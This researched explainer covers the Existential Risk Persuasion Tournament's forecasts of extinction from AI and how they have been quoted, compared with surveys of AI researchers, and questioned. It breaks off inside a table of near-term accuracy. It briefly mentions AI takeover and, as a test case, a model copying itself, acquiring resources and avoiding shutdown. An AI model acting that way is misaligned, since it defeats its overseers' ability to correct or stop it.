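# How the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has been used in debates over AI risk estimates

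## What did the tournament find, and which of its numbers were repeated?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting study that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. FRI, which studies how people make predictions and how they could make better ones, asked 169 participants how likely nuclear war, artificial intelligence and other threats were to kill a large part of humanity, or nearly all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. It published the results in July 2023, during a public argument about whether AI could wipe out humanity, and people with very different views on that question have quoted the AI figures since.

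### Who took part and what they did

About half of the participants were superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a couple of years. The rest were experts, most of whom worked on these risks in universities, research labs or think tanks. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI, and the "expert" figures for AI come from that group.

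FRI has published two conflicting counts of the superforecasters and experts who took part. Rose Hadshar, in a post on AI risk that she wrote with FRI for the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers), gave 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. FRI repeated those counts in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Bridget Williams, in another post from the same series, gave 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's own table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 took part.

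The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. FRI then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, and later mixed them so that they could argue with each other. Each team wrote up the main arguments its members had made, and FRI gave prizes for good written reasoning. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament's forecasts about biological disasters, participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

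### Paying for answers nobody can check

In an ordinary forecasting tournament, the organisers wait to see what happens and then pay forecasters according to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best by stating the probability they really believe. This method doesn't work for a question about 2100, because nobody will wait 78 years for a bonus and nobody would be alive to collect it if humanity went extinct.

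For dates after 2030, FRI used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and the other experts would forecast. The closer these predictions were to each group's actual forecasts, the higher the participant scored. So a participant who believed the chance of human extinction from AI was 10% could submit that number and still score well by predicting about 0.4% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts.

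In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), written before the tournament began, Tetlock and two colleagues argued that questions about existential risk need some measure besides accuracy because feedback is so slow, and that researchers can instead score how well forecasters predict each other's judgments. This method had some experimental support. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to it and others to a proper scoring rule, on questions whose answers later became known. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. Nobody has shown that this result carries over to forecasts eighty years out.

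The scoring matters because the forecasters who scored better were also less worried about AI. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on reciprocal scoring gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, while the top fifth of AI experts, a group of five people, gave 0.24%. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better than experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so familiarity might explain their edge as well as foresight does.

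### The medians

FRI asked about two outcomes. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which at today's population is roughly 800 million people. Extinction meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000, whether or not the survivors could rebuild. These were the median answers for 2100:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, all causes | 9% | 20% |
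| Extinction, all causes | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the first two rows come from every field in the tournament. In the last two they are the AI experts only.

The groups' medians for extinction from AI by 2100 differ about eightfold, and people who mention the tournament usually have this comparison in mind. The gap is much wider for nearer dates. For 2050 the medians were 0.03% and 1.1%, and for 2030 they were 0.0001% and 0.02%, a factor of 200. The superforecasters still considered AI a significant risk relative to the others. They put a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, but their median for nuclear extinction was 0.074%, about a fifth of their median for extinction from AI. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new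 researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The tournament's organizers hoped participants would persuade one another, but few changed their minds, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, FRI's July 2023 summary. This was true even of the most active participants, and even though money was offered for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the study, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence in a textbook way, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, on questions where they would never be embarrassed by the outcome. They add that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried everyone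 else was about the long run.

Some participants had a more mundane explanation. In the comments under FRI's announcement, one recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the question's details had faded. Another doubted that comment threads could work and had wanted to set up calls throughout the tournament. These accounts don't rule out the psychological explanation, but they make it harder to conclude that each side heard the other's best arguments and remained unpersuaded.

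### What the press and later writers repeated

The table has eight numbers in it, and most people who cite the tournament have room for one or two.

Press coverage began by contrasting the two groups. In July 2023 The Economist published *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, with a subheading that said professional superforecasters "are more optimistic about the future than AI experts". That is accurate, but an editor could as fairly have written that AI experts see a one in eight chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity. The article itself was more balanced. One passage gave all four AI medians, named both groups and distinguished catastrophe from extinction. Digital Watch, a site that tracks internet policy, reproduced that passage but also emphasised optimism in its headline, *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

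In *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?*, a blog post of 21 July 2023, the blogger wrote "I trust superforecasters over domain experts", citing the superforecasters' better track record, and repeated their estimates of 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction from all causes. The blogger clearly defined both outcomes but described the experts' percentages only as higher, and put "experts" in quotation marks. The blogger still concluded from the tournament that both groups rank AI turning on humans high among the threats.

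FRI's own posts presented the results in different ways. Its announcement opened with the all-cause medians for both groups, experts first. Hadshar's post on AI risk starts with four points about what superforecasters thought and gives the AI experts' 3% in the fifth. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, confused two sets of figures when speaking from memory. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he first correctly gave the all-cause extinction figures as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but later gave the same pair, with an "I think", as the figures for extinction from AI. That is double the experts' actual figure for AI and nearly triple the superforecasters'.

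The clearest case of one tournament figure being repeated without the others is in economics. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much a society should pay to avoid a disaster caused by AI. "P(doom)" is a common name for someone's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes away its control over its future. In the April 2026 version, a table of illustrative scenarios lists well-known estimates, from above 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky to below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun. One row gives an estimate of 0.38%, lists its author as "Superforecasters" (the quotation marks are the paper's) and names the scenario "Nothing Ever Changes". The AI experts' 3% does not appear.

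Growiec and Prettner build each row from four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it then takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and that, if its goals are good at first, nobody can correct them when they later go wrong (p₄). The formula is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

For the superforecasters, the economists use 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives 0.002 + 0.0018, or 0.38%. They say that these inputs are their own illustrations and that no one has asked experts for the components, but FRI had asked for something close to the first one. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AI that could fully substitute for human labour by 2070. If such AI did arrive by then, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1%. The economists'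 inputs imply a 1.9% chance once the AI exists, which is not far from that estimate.

The scenario's name is harder to defend, because the same superforecasters did not forecast as if nothing ever changes. According to FRI's summary, they gave even odds that by 2060 there would be an advanced AI system able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person) and do well on several other demanding tasks. They also gave a 9% chance that some disaster would kill a tenth of humanity. The definitions also differ, since p(doom) in the paper includes permanent loss of control with billions still alive, and the tournament's 0.38% does not. These problems don't weaken the paper's main argument that even a small probability of doom justifies heavy spending on safety.

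Growiec and Prettner took their estimates from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI puts the superforecasters near the bottom, just above LeCun, and adds in brackets that domain experts in the same study gave 3% for "AI x-risk" and 12% for an AI catastrophe. Higher estimates help PauseAI's campaign, but it included figures from both the superforecasters and the experts. Growiec and Prettner left out the experts' figures when they turned the list into a column in a table.

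The trade publication IDM made the opposite choice and repeated only the higher figure. Its 2026 report, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, is mainly about a newer study of 272 experts, but it adds that an earlier FRI tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century "near 3 per cent". IDM does not mention which group gave that figure, that the forecasts date from 2022, or that a second group in the same tournament gave a figure eight times lower. A reader would reasonably assume that the tournament had produced one answer. Presenting the two studies together is also confusing because they define "catastrophe" differently. In the newer study it can mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the tournament's threshold was about 800 times as many deaths.

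Some citations include more of the context. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament's forecasts as "the gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological disasters, but immediately warns that they may be wrong and that the two groups disagree substantially.

People who quote the medians rarely mention how widely the answers varied. Many superforecasters gave answers far from their group's median of 0.38%. A member of the tournament team wrote in the comments under FRI's summary that, for the 2030 question on AI extinction, the median was one in a million, the lowest answer was zero, and the highest in the first stage was 21.9%. The AI experts' answers for 2100, excluding two outliers, ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. FRI published confidence intervals, and those for extinction from all causes look narrow, but they show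 how precisely the study estimated each group's median, not how much its members agreed or how sure any of them felt.

People who repeat the tournament's numbers leave out the date almost as often. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In its 2023 summary, FRI reported that the tournament's forecasts for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 and for the price of computing power had already proved inaccurate. FRI itself now cites newer figures. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which launched FRI's dashboard of risk forecasts made by AI models, cited expert estimates of 0.3% for a catastrophe involving AI by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These came from LEAP, a panel of experts that FRI has surveyed repeatedly since 2025. The tournament's AI experts had given 0.35% and 5% for the same years, but they were a different and much smaller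 group, so the lower estimate for 2050 does not show that anyone changed their mind.

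## How do its numbers compare with surveys of AI researchers and with individual estimates?

The tournament's 3% came from about 30 AI experts. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked thousands of AI researchers similar questions, and their median answer is usually 5%. The questions differ enough that neither number confirms the other, even though the two are close.

### The AI Impacts surveys

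In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the survey as the largest of its kind.

Extinction came up twice. Respondents first had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then gave probabilities for five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These are the results from AI Impacts'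 *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023):

| Outcome | Cause in the question | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | High-level machine intelligence, assumed to exist | None | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | "future AI advances" | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 10% | 19.4% |
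| Extinction or disempowerment | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 14.4% |

The 10% median for the question about losing control of AI is odd because it is twice the median for the more general question, about AI advances destroying or disempowering humanity. Losing control is only one way that could happen, so its median should have been lower. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and wording alone can apparently double the median.

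The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. In the journal version of the study, Grace and her colleagues report that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers taking part, and released the results in September 2026. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers' late-2024 views of AI therefore already look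 out of date.

### Why 5% and 3% answer different questions

AI Impacts would count a permanent AI takeover in which eight billion people lived on without any say in how the world was run, but the tournament would not, because almost everyone would still be alive. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents wrote in about other outcomes. If a fifth of the 5% were for extinction, a typical respondent would put extinction at 1%, which in ratio terms is about midway between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and its AI experts (3%).

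The deadlines also differ. The tournament's questions ended in 2100, while most of AI Impacts' questions had no end date. This probably matters less, because AI Impacts respondents who saw a 100-year limit gave the same median as those who saw no limit.

AI Impacts offered participants $50 regardless of their answers, and the survey took about 15 minutes. Tournament participants spent far more time, under reciprocal scoring, and were shown earlier estimates. FRI's background material on AI listed seven previous forecasts and survey results, four of which were exactly 5%. A commenter on Hadshar's post suspected that the AI experts had not dared to stray far from that number. If so, the 3% partly reflects older surveys and can't confirm them. Another participant, who had put extinction from AI at 22%, thought the material had kept people's estimates down because it included a 10% estimate by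 the philosopher Toby Ord, and forecasters may have been reluctant to look more extreme than that.

AI Impacts and FRI also recruited their experts differently. AI Impacts tried to contact every author at its chosen venues, while FRI's experts had signed up for a long tournament about existential risk. Across all fields, 42% of FRI's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

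### The researchers who didn't answer

The AI Impacts survey also has a sampling problem, because 85% of the people it contacted did not reply. In January 2024 a commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), an online summary of the results, argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, and that these people may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently, a problem known as non-response bias.

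Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end. She calculates that the medians would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the questions had been the least worried people in the sample.

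Her best evidence comes from respondents who told AI Impacts they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the topic a particular interest of theirs.

That addresses the suspicion that AI safety enthusiasts produced the 5% well, but it addresses the commenter's worry that unconcerned people stayed away less well. Some researchers do refuse to take part on principle. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents to its 2024 survey for their reasons, only 12 replied, and two of them said they feared such research could have harmful consequences, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present ones.

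A modest bias would also be enough to move the median. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for the whole group would be below 5%. Differences of that size exist among the respondents themselves. Of those who had worked in their field for 20 years or more, 48% gave at least 5%. The finding that many AI researchers take the possibility seriously is much more secure than the exact median, and Grace gives this as a main reason for running the survey, since people used to say that nobody working in AI was worried. She calls the forecasts themselves rough estimates, which seems right given that people who had barely considered the question gave the same median as everyone else.

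### Safety leaders and individuals

People who work on these risks for a living give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

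The summit's question covered every cause, so its 25% is more comparable to the tournament's figures for extinction from all causes, 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, than to the tournament's 3%. Even those all-cause figures leave out disempowerment. One attendee put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. The summit's sample was also extremely selective, because few people build a career on a danger they think is negligible. A critic commenting on the results objected that the organisers had picked guests partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them memos defending those ideas, and then polled them.

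Individual estimates vary even more, and people often repeat them without their exact terms. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in September 2026 that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly, which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Ord's 10%, from his book *The Precipice* (2020), is for an existential catastrophe caused by AI within a hundred years, meaning the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, which some people could survive. At the low end, Yann LeCun's estimate of below 0.01% is less than a thirtieth of the superforecasters' median.

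Several people at AI companies commented publicly on the risk in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", without a probability. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", but did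 not specify a timeframe.

One person's estimates of AI risk can differ widely depending on the outcome. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to literal extinction within 300 years about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly 9% for extinction. A journalist could quote either the 35% or the 9%, but only the 9% is for extinction, as the tournament's 3% is.

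### What the deadline does to a number

Hubinger's "more than 10%" sounds about three times as worried as the tournament's AI experts. But he was speaking of one decade and they were forecasting over 78 years. One way to compare them is to pretend that the risk is the same every year. If *r* is the yearly risk and *P* the total probability over *n* years, then

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, so r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

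Taking Hubinger's figure as exactly 10%:

| Estimate | Period | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 10% | 10 years | 1.05% |
| Ord, 10% | 100 years | 0.105% |
| Tournament AI experts, 3% | 78 years | 0.039% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 0.38% | 78 years | 0.005% |

Converting the estimates to yearly risk widens the gap between Hubinger and the AI experts from threefold to about 27-fold. Hubinger and Ord gave the same percentage, but over different periods, so Hubinger's yearly risk is ten times Ord's. If Hubinger's yearly risk of 1.05% lasted for 78 years, it would add up to a 56% chance of extinction.

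The constant rate is only an illustration, and probably nobody in the table believes in it. Someone who expects one dangerous period in the next few years, while companies first build AI systems more capable than people, could give 10% for the decade and hardly more for the century. The tournament's AI experts also expected the risk to change over time. Their medians imply a yearly risk about twenty times higher between 2030 and 2050 than before 2030.

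### Percentages or odds

These figures call for caution because the way a question is asked can greatly change the answers. In a side experiment to the tournament, FRI asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. FRI gave others some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. FRI changed the format and added the examples together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

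Some readers took this as a reason to doubt expert estimates too. The commenter who suspected the AI experts of anchoring on 5% argued that if the public is this suggestible, experts probably are too. Grace disagrees in the AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that a researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that it's hard to see why they would write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and those can't all be attempts to express a tiny number. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give answers similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't. Their answers should be lower if they had come across other rare events and rethought their estimates.

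Grace's point about whole numbers is evidence against rounding error, but weaker evidence against the possibility that many respondents have no settled number in mind and produce one that suits the format. The comparison with people who have thought more is also hard to interpret, since worry may have made them think about it. Her stronger points are that she knows of only one observation of the effect, and that nobody has shown that answers given as odds are more reliable. AI Impacts could settle part of this by asking some of the researchers it surveys for odds, since it already assigns different wordings at random.

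### Newer figures

The Forecasting Research Institute has since collected forecasts from other groups, mostly about catastrophe rather than extinction. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results for May and June 2026 from LEAP, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 5%. Their median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

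Superforecasters in LEAP sometimes gave higher risk estimates than experts. For a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70% and the median expert 62%.

The median forecast of four AI models in September 2026 was a 12.3% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, according to AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of forecasts by AI models. Their median for 2050 was 6%, three times the LEAP experts' figure, and individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

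The estimates from the tournament's AI experts (12%), the LEAP experts (5%) and AIRO (12.3%) come from different kinds of forecasters, so they don't necessarily show that worry fell by more than half after 2022 and then rose again within three months. The tournament's AI experts had volunteered for months of argument, LEAP has a separate panel answering shorter surveys, and AIRO uses only AI models. Those models' training data probably included material about the tournament, so their closeness to its 12% may not be independent support. AIRO also keeps only the four highest-scoring models that qualify, each from a different model family, so its median can move when a new model replaces an old one, even if nothing in the world has changed.

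Measuring a trend requires asking the same kind of people the same question more than once. AI Impacts' surveys come closest to this, although the 2023 survey drew researchers from six publication venues instead of two. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016.

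## Are the superforecasters' low figures a reason to worry less?

The case for worrying less starts with the superforecasters' records of accurate forecasting. Few of them also had a career stake in the danger. Only 11% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year on work related to existential risk, compared with 44% of the experts. After months in which they could hear the experts' case, their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was still 0.38%. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave even lower estimates.

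A reader commenting on Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up to the tournament, argued that the superforecasters' low figures are a reason to worry less. Long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, the reader wrote, so if such an argument doesn't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it is probably wrong too. The reader also thought that people who work on AI safety have much more reason to fool themselves than superforecasters do, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses very little by admitting that the risk is 2% and not 0.1%.

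Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, where events might soon have proved them wrong. This pattern fits the suspicion, but it would also appear if those participants sincerely thought that AI would become dangerous only once it was far more capable than in 2022.

Other readers argued about which group had the relevant knowledge. AI experts know about software, but a forecast of extinction also depends on wars, weapons and how governments respond to threats, which superforecasters have practised predicting for years. On the other hand, anyone forecasting a war or an election can look up how often similar things happened before, but there is no such record for machines smarter than people.

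### Is it reasonable to disagree with the panel?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussed this problem in *The Extinction Tournament* (July 2023). He was more worried than the superforecasters, and wrote that the study could have been designed to make him sweat. He asked whether anyone is allowed to simply disagree with a poll of top experts and proven forecasters that used proper incentives and the best methods of combining their answers.

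Alexander had some reasons to discount the low figures. Many participants hadn't met the arguments about AI extinction before, and he doubted that even a smart person could absorb them in a couple of months of discussion, in between a dozen other questions. He had also already heard the sceptics' arguments and thought they were bad. This second reason is weak, since people who disagree with a panel nearly always think its arguments are bad. One commenter replied that he had the same reaction to the arguments for AI doom, and that he thought a ten-year-old could follow them.

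As a compromise, Alexander suggested generally acting on the outside view while keeping the inside-view estimate intact. The outside view here is what a person would believe by looking only at what well-informed people think, and the inside view is what they conclude from their own reasoning. Suppose someone's own reasoning gives a 20% chance of extinction, and they would lower it to 5% out of respect for the panel. They would make decisions as if the risk were 5% but still tell people that their own estimate was 20%. If they reported 5%, anyone who averaged their answer with the tournament's would be counting the tournament twice.

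This is sensible advice about reporting estimates, but it doesn't settle how much to worry. The panel was split, so someone who wants to act on the outside view still has to choose 0.38%, 3% or something in between. Another commenter pointed out that how much respect a panel deserves also depends on the field. Passengers should let the pilot land the plane because pilots routinely do it successfully, but professional stock pickers do no better than chance, even though they know far more than their customers.

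### What the discussions were like

The superforecasters' resistance to the experts' case is impressive only if they heard a good version of it, and several participants doubt that they did. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, described the experience in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to cover more. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on the few disagreements that mattered most, such as how suddenly AI might go from human level to far beyond it. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he never got them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery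 how an AI could understand cause and effect, and who became less sure of this after McCluskey pointed to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. But he saw only a small fraction of the participants, and FRI's experts included well-published researchers from leading AI labs. Superforecasters became more sceptical about AI during the discussions, which he called clear evidence for scepticism, but he didn't know how much weight to give it. Since neither group seemed to know much that he didn't, he suspected that many of the changes were "the blind leading the blind". He gave more weight to the fact that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, grew more worried after the tournament ended.

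Discussion did bring participants together on one AI question, the cost of the computing power for the largest AI experiment, but it seems to have made the experts' forecast worse. The experts began at $10 billion and came down to $180 million, close to everyone else. McCluskey's own median for 2030 was $12 billion, and when he wrote his post in 2023, he had already seen an estimate of as much as $150 million for Anthropic's next model.

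Participants who commented on Astral Codex Ten were blunter. One believed FRI had counted them as a superforecaster but said they weren't one. They said only about a third of their group joined the discussion, which was barely better than ordinary internet argument. One member of the group held that humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. A biology expert admitted to copying everyone else's answers on AI because they had little to add. Those answers wouldn't have affected the 3% figure, which came only from AI experts, but the admission suggests that some forecasts involved little independent thought.

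Another participant agreed with McCluskey that the discussion was shallow, but blamed the people concerned about AI. In this person's experience, most of them had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with serious critics. If that is right, a better-informed debate might have lowered the experts' estimates instead of raising the superforecasters'. An expert who commented on McCluskey's post remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by bringing up points they hadn't considered and clearing up misreadings of the questions.

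Anchoring on the estimates in FRI's background material might help explain the experts' 3%, but it doesn't explain the superforecasters' 0.38% well, because most of those estimates were much higher and would have pulled that figure up.

### Which experts signed up, and which stayed

The experts were an unusual sample too. Their closer ties to effective altruism probably raised their median, though it's hard to know by how much, since some people join the movement because they are already worried. The AI Impacts surveys are some evidence that these ties don't explain the whole figure, because most of their respondents had no particular interest in AI risk and still gave similar medians, though for a broader outcome.

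Experts were also much more likely to drop out, with 51% leaving compared with 19% of superforecasters. One reader of the results suggested this was because superforecasters already see themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments, while joining one is a strange thing for a university researcher to do. The experts who stayed may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone.

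Nobody has tested this, but it fits one participant's account. This person, who was neither an academic nor a superforecaster, doubted that any of the risks were serious and got tired of rewording the same doubt for question after question. It felt "a bit like a push poll", a survey designed to plant an opinion, and the person quit. If many sceptical experts left for similar reasons, the remaining experts would be more worried than experts in general. Their departure may also have affected the people who stayed. McCluskey counted 88 superforecasters and 27 AI experts who answered the question about extinction from AI, and he thought this imbalance created mild peer pressure against the experts' position.

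In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that the superforecasters might not know enough about the topic, that the experts might be biased towards overestimating the risks, and that both groups could be wrong. He thought the forecasts were useful mainly as a reference point for policy debates, where people could say whether they were more or less worried than the participants and what they thought the participants had missed.

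### Eight more weeks of argument

FRI tried to fix the shallow discussion in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people for eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

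The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their estimates said the change wasn't due to arguments they had heard during the project.

People sometimes quote the 0.12% as another superforecaster estimate. In a LessWrong discussion, *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, one person used it to set out the argument for deferring to superforecasters, but added that the superforecasters weren't really answering the question. Someone else pointed out that the study had deliberately selected forecasters who were sceptical of AI extinction. FRI chose both groups because they disagreed, so neither figure is a new measurement of what superforecasters or experts in general believe.

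The follow-up is more useful for what it revealed about the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they hadn't engaged with or understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. But one reader found an important gap in the sceptics' summary of the concerned side. It left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Karger responded to such criticism in his podcast interview by saying there is no evidence people would have agreed even after 1,000 hours.

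The researchers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds about the larger issue, that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said that if it happened they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The researchers expected the answer to one of their top cruxes to close, on average, only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

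The two groups' views were closer than their headline numbers. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that within 1,000 years AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or a severe loss of well-being. They differed mostly over timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

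This is only a limited reason to worry less. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be difficult even for an advanced AI, but they didn't think the danger was imaginary or that people would certainly deal with it. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. A good record of forecasting elections and wars doesn't show which starting point is better, but people can check whether AI is changing slowly.

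### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasting questions had answers. FRI scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and discussed the results in a companion post, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

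| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
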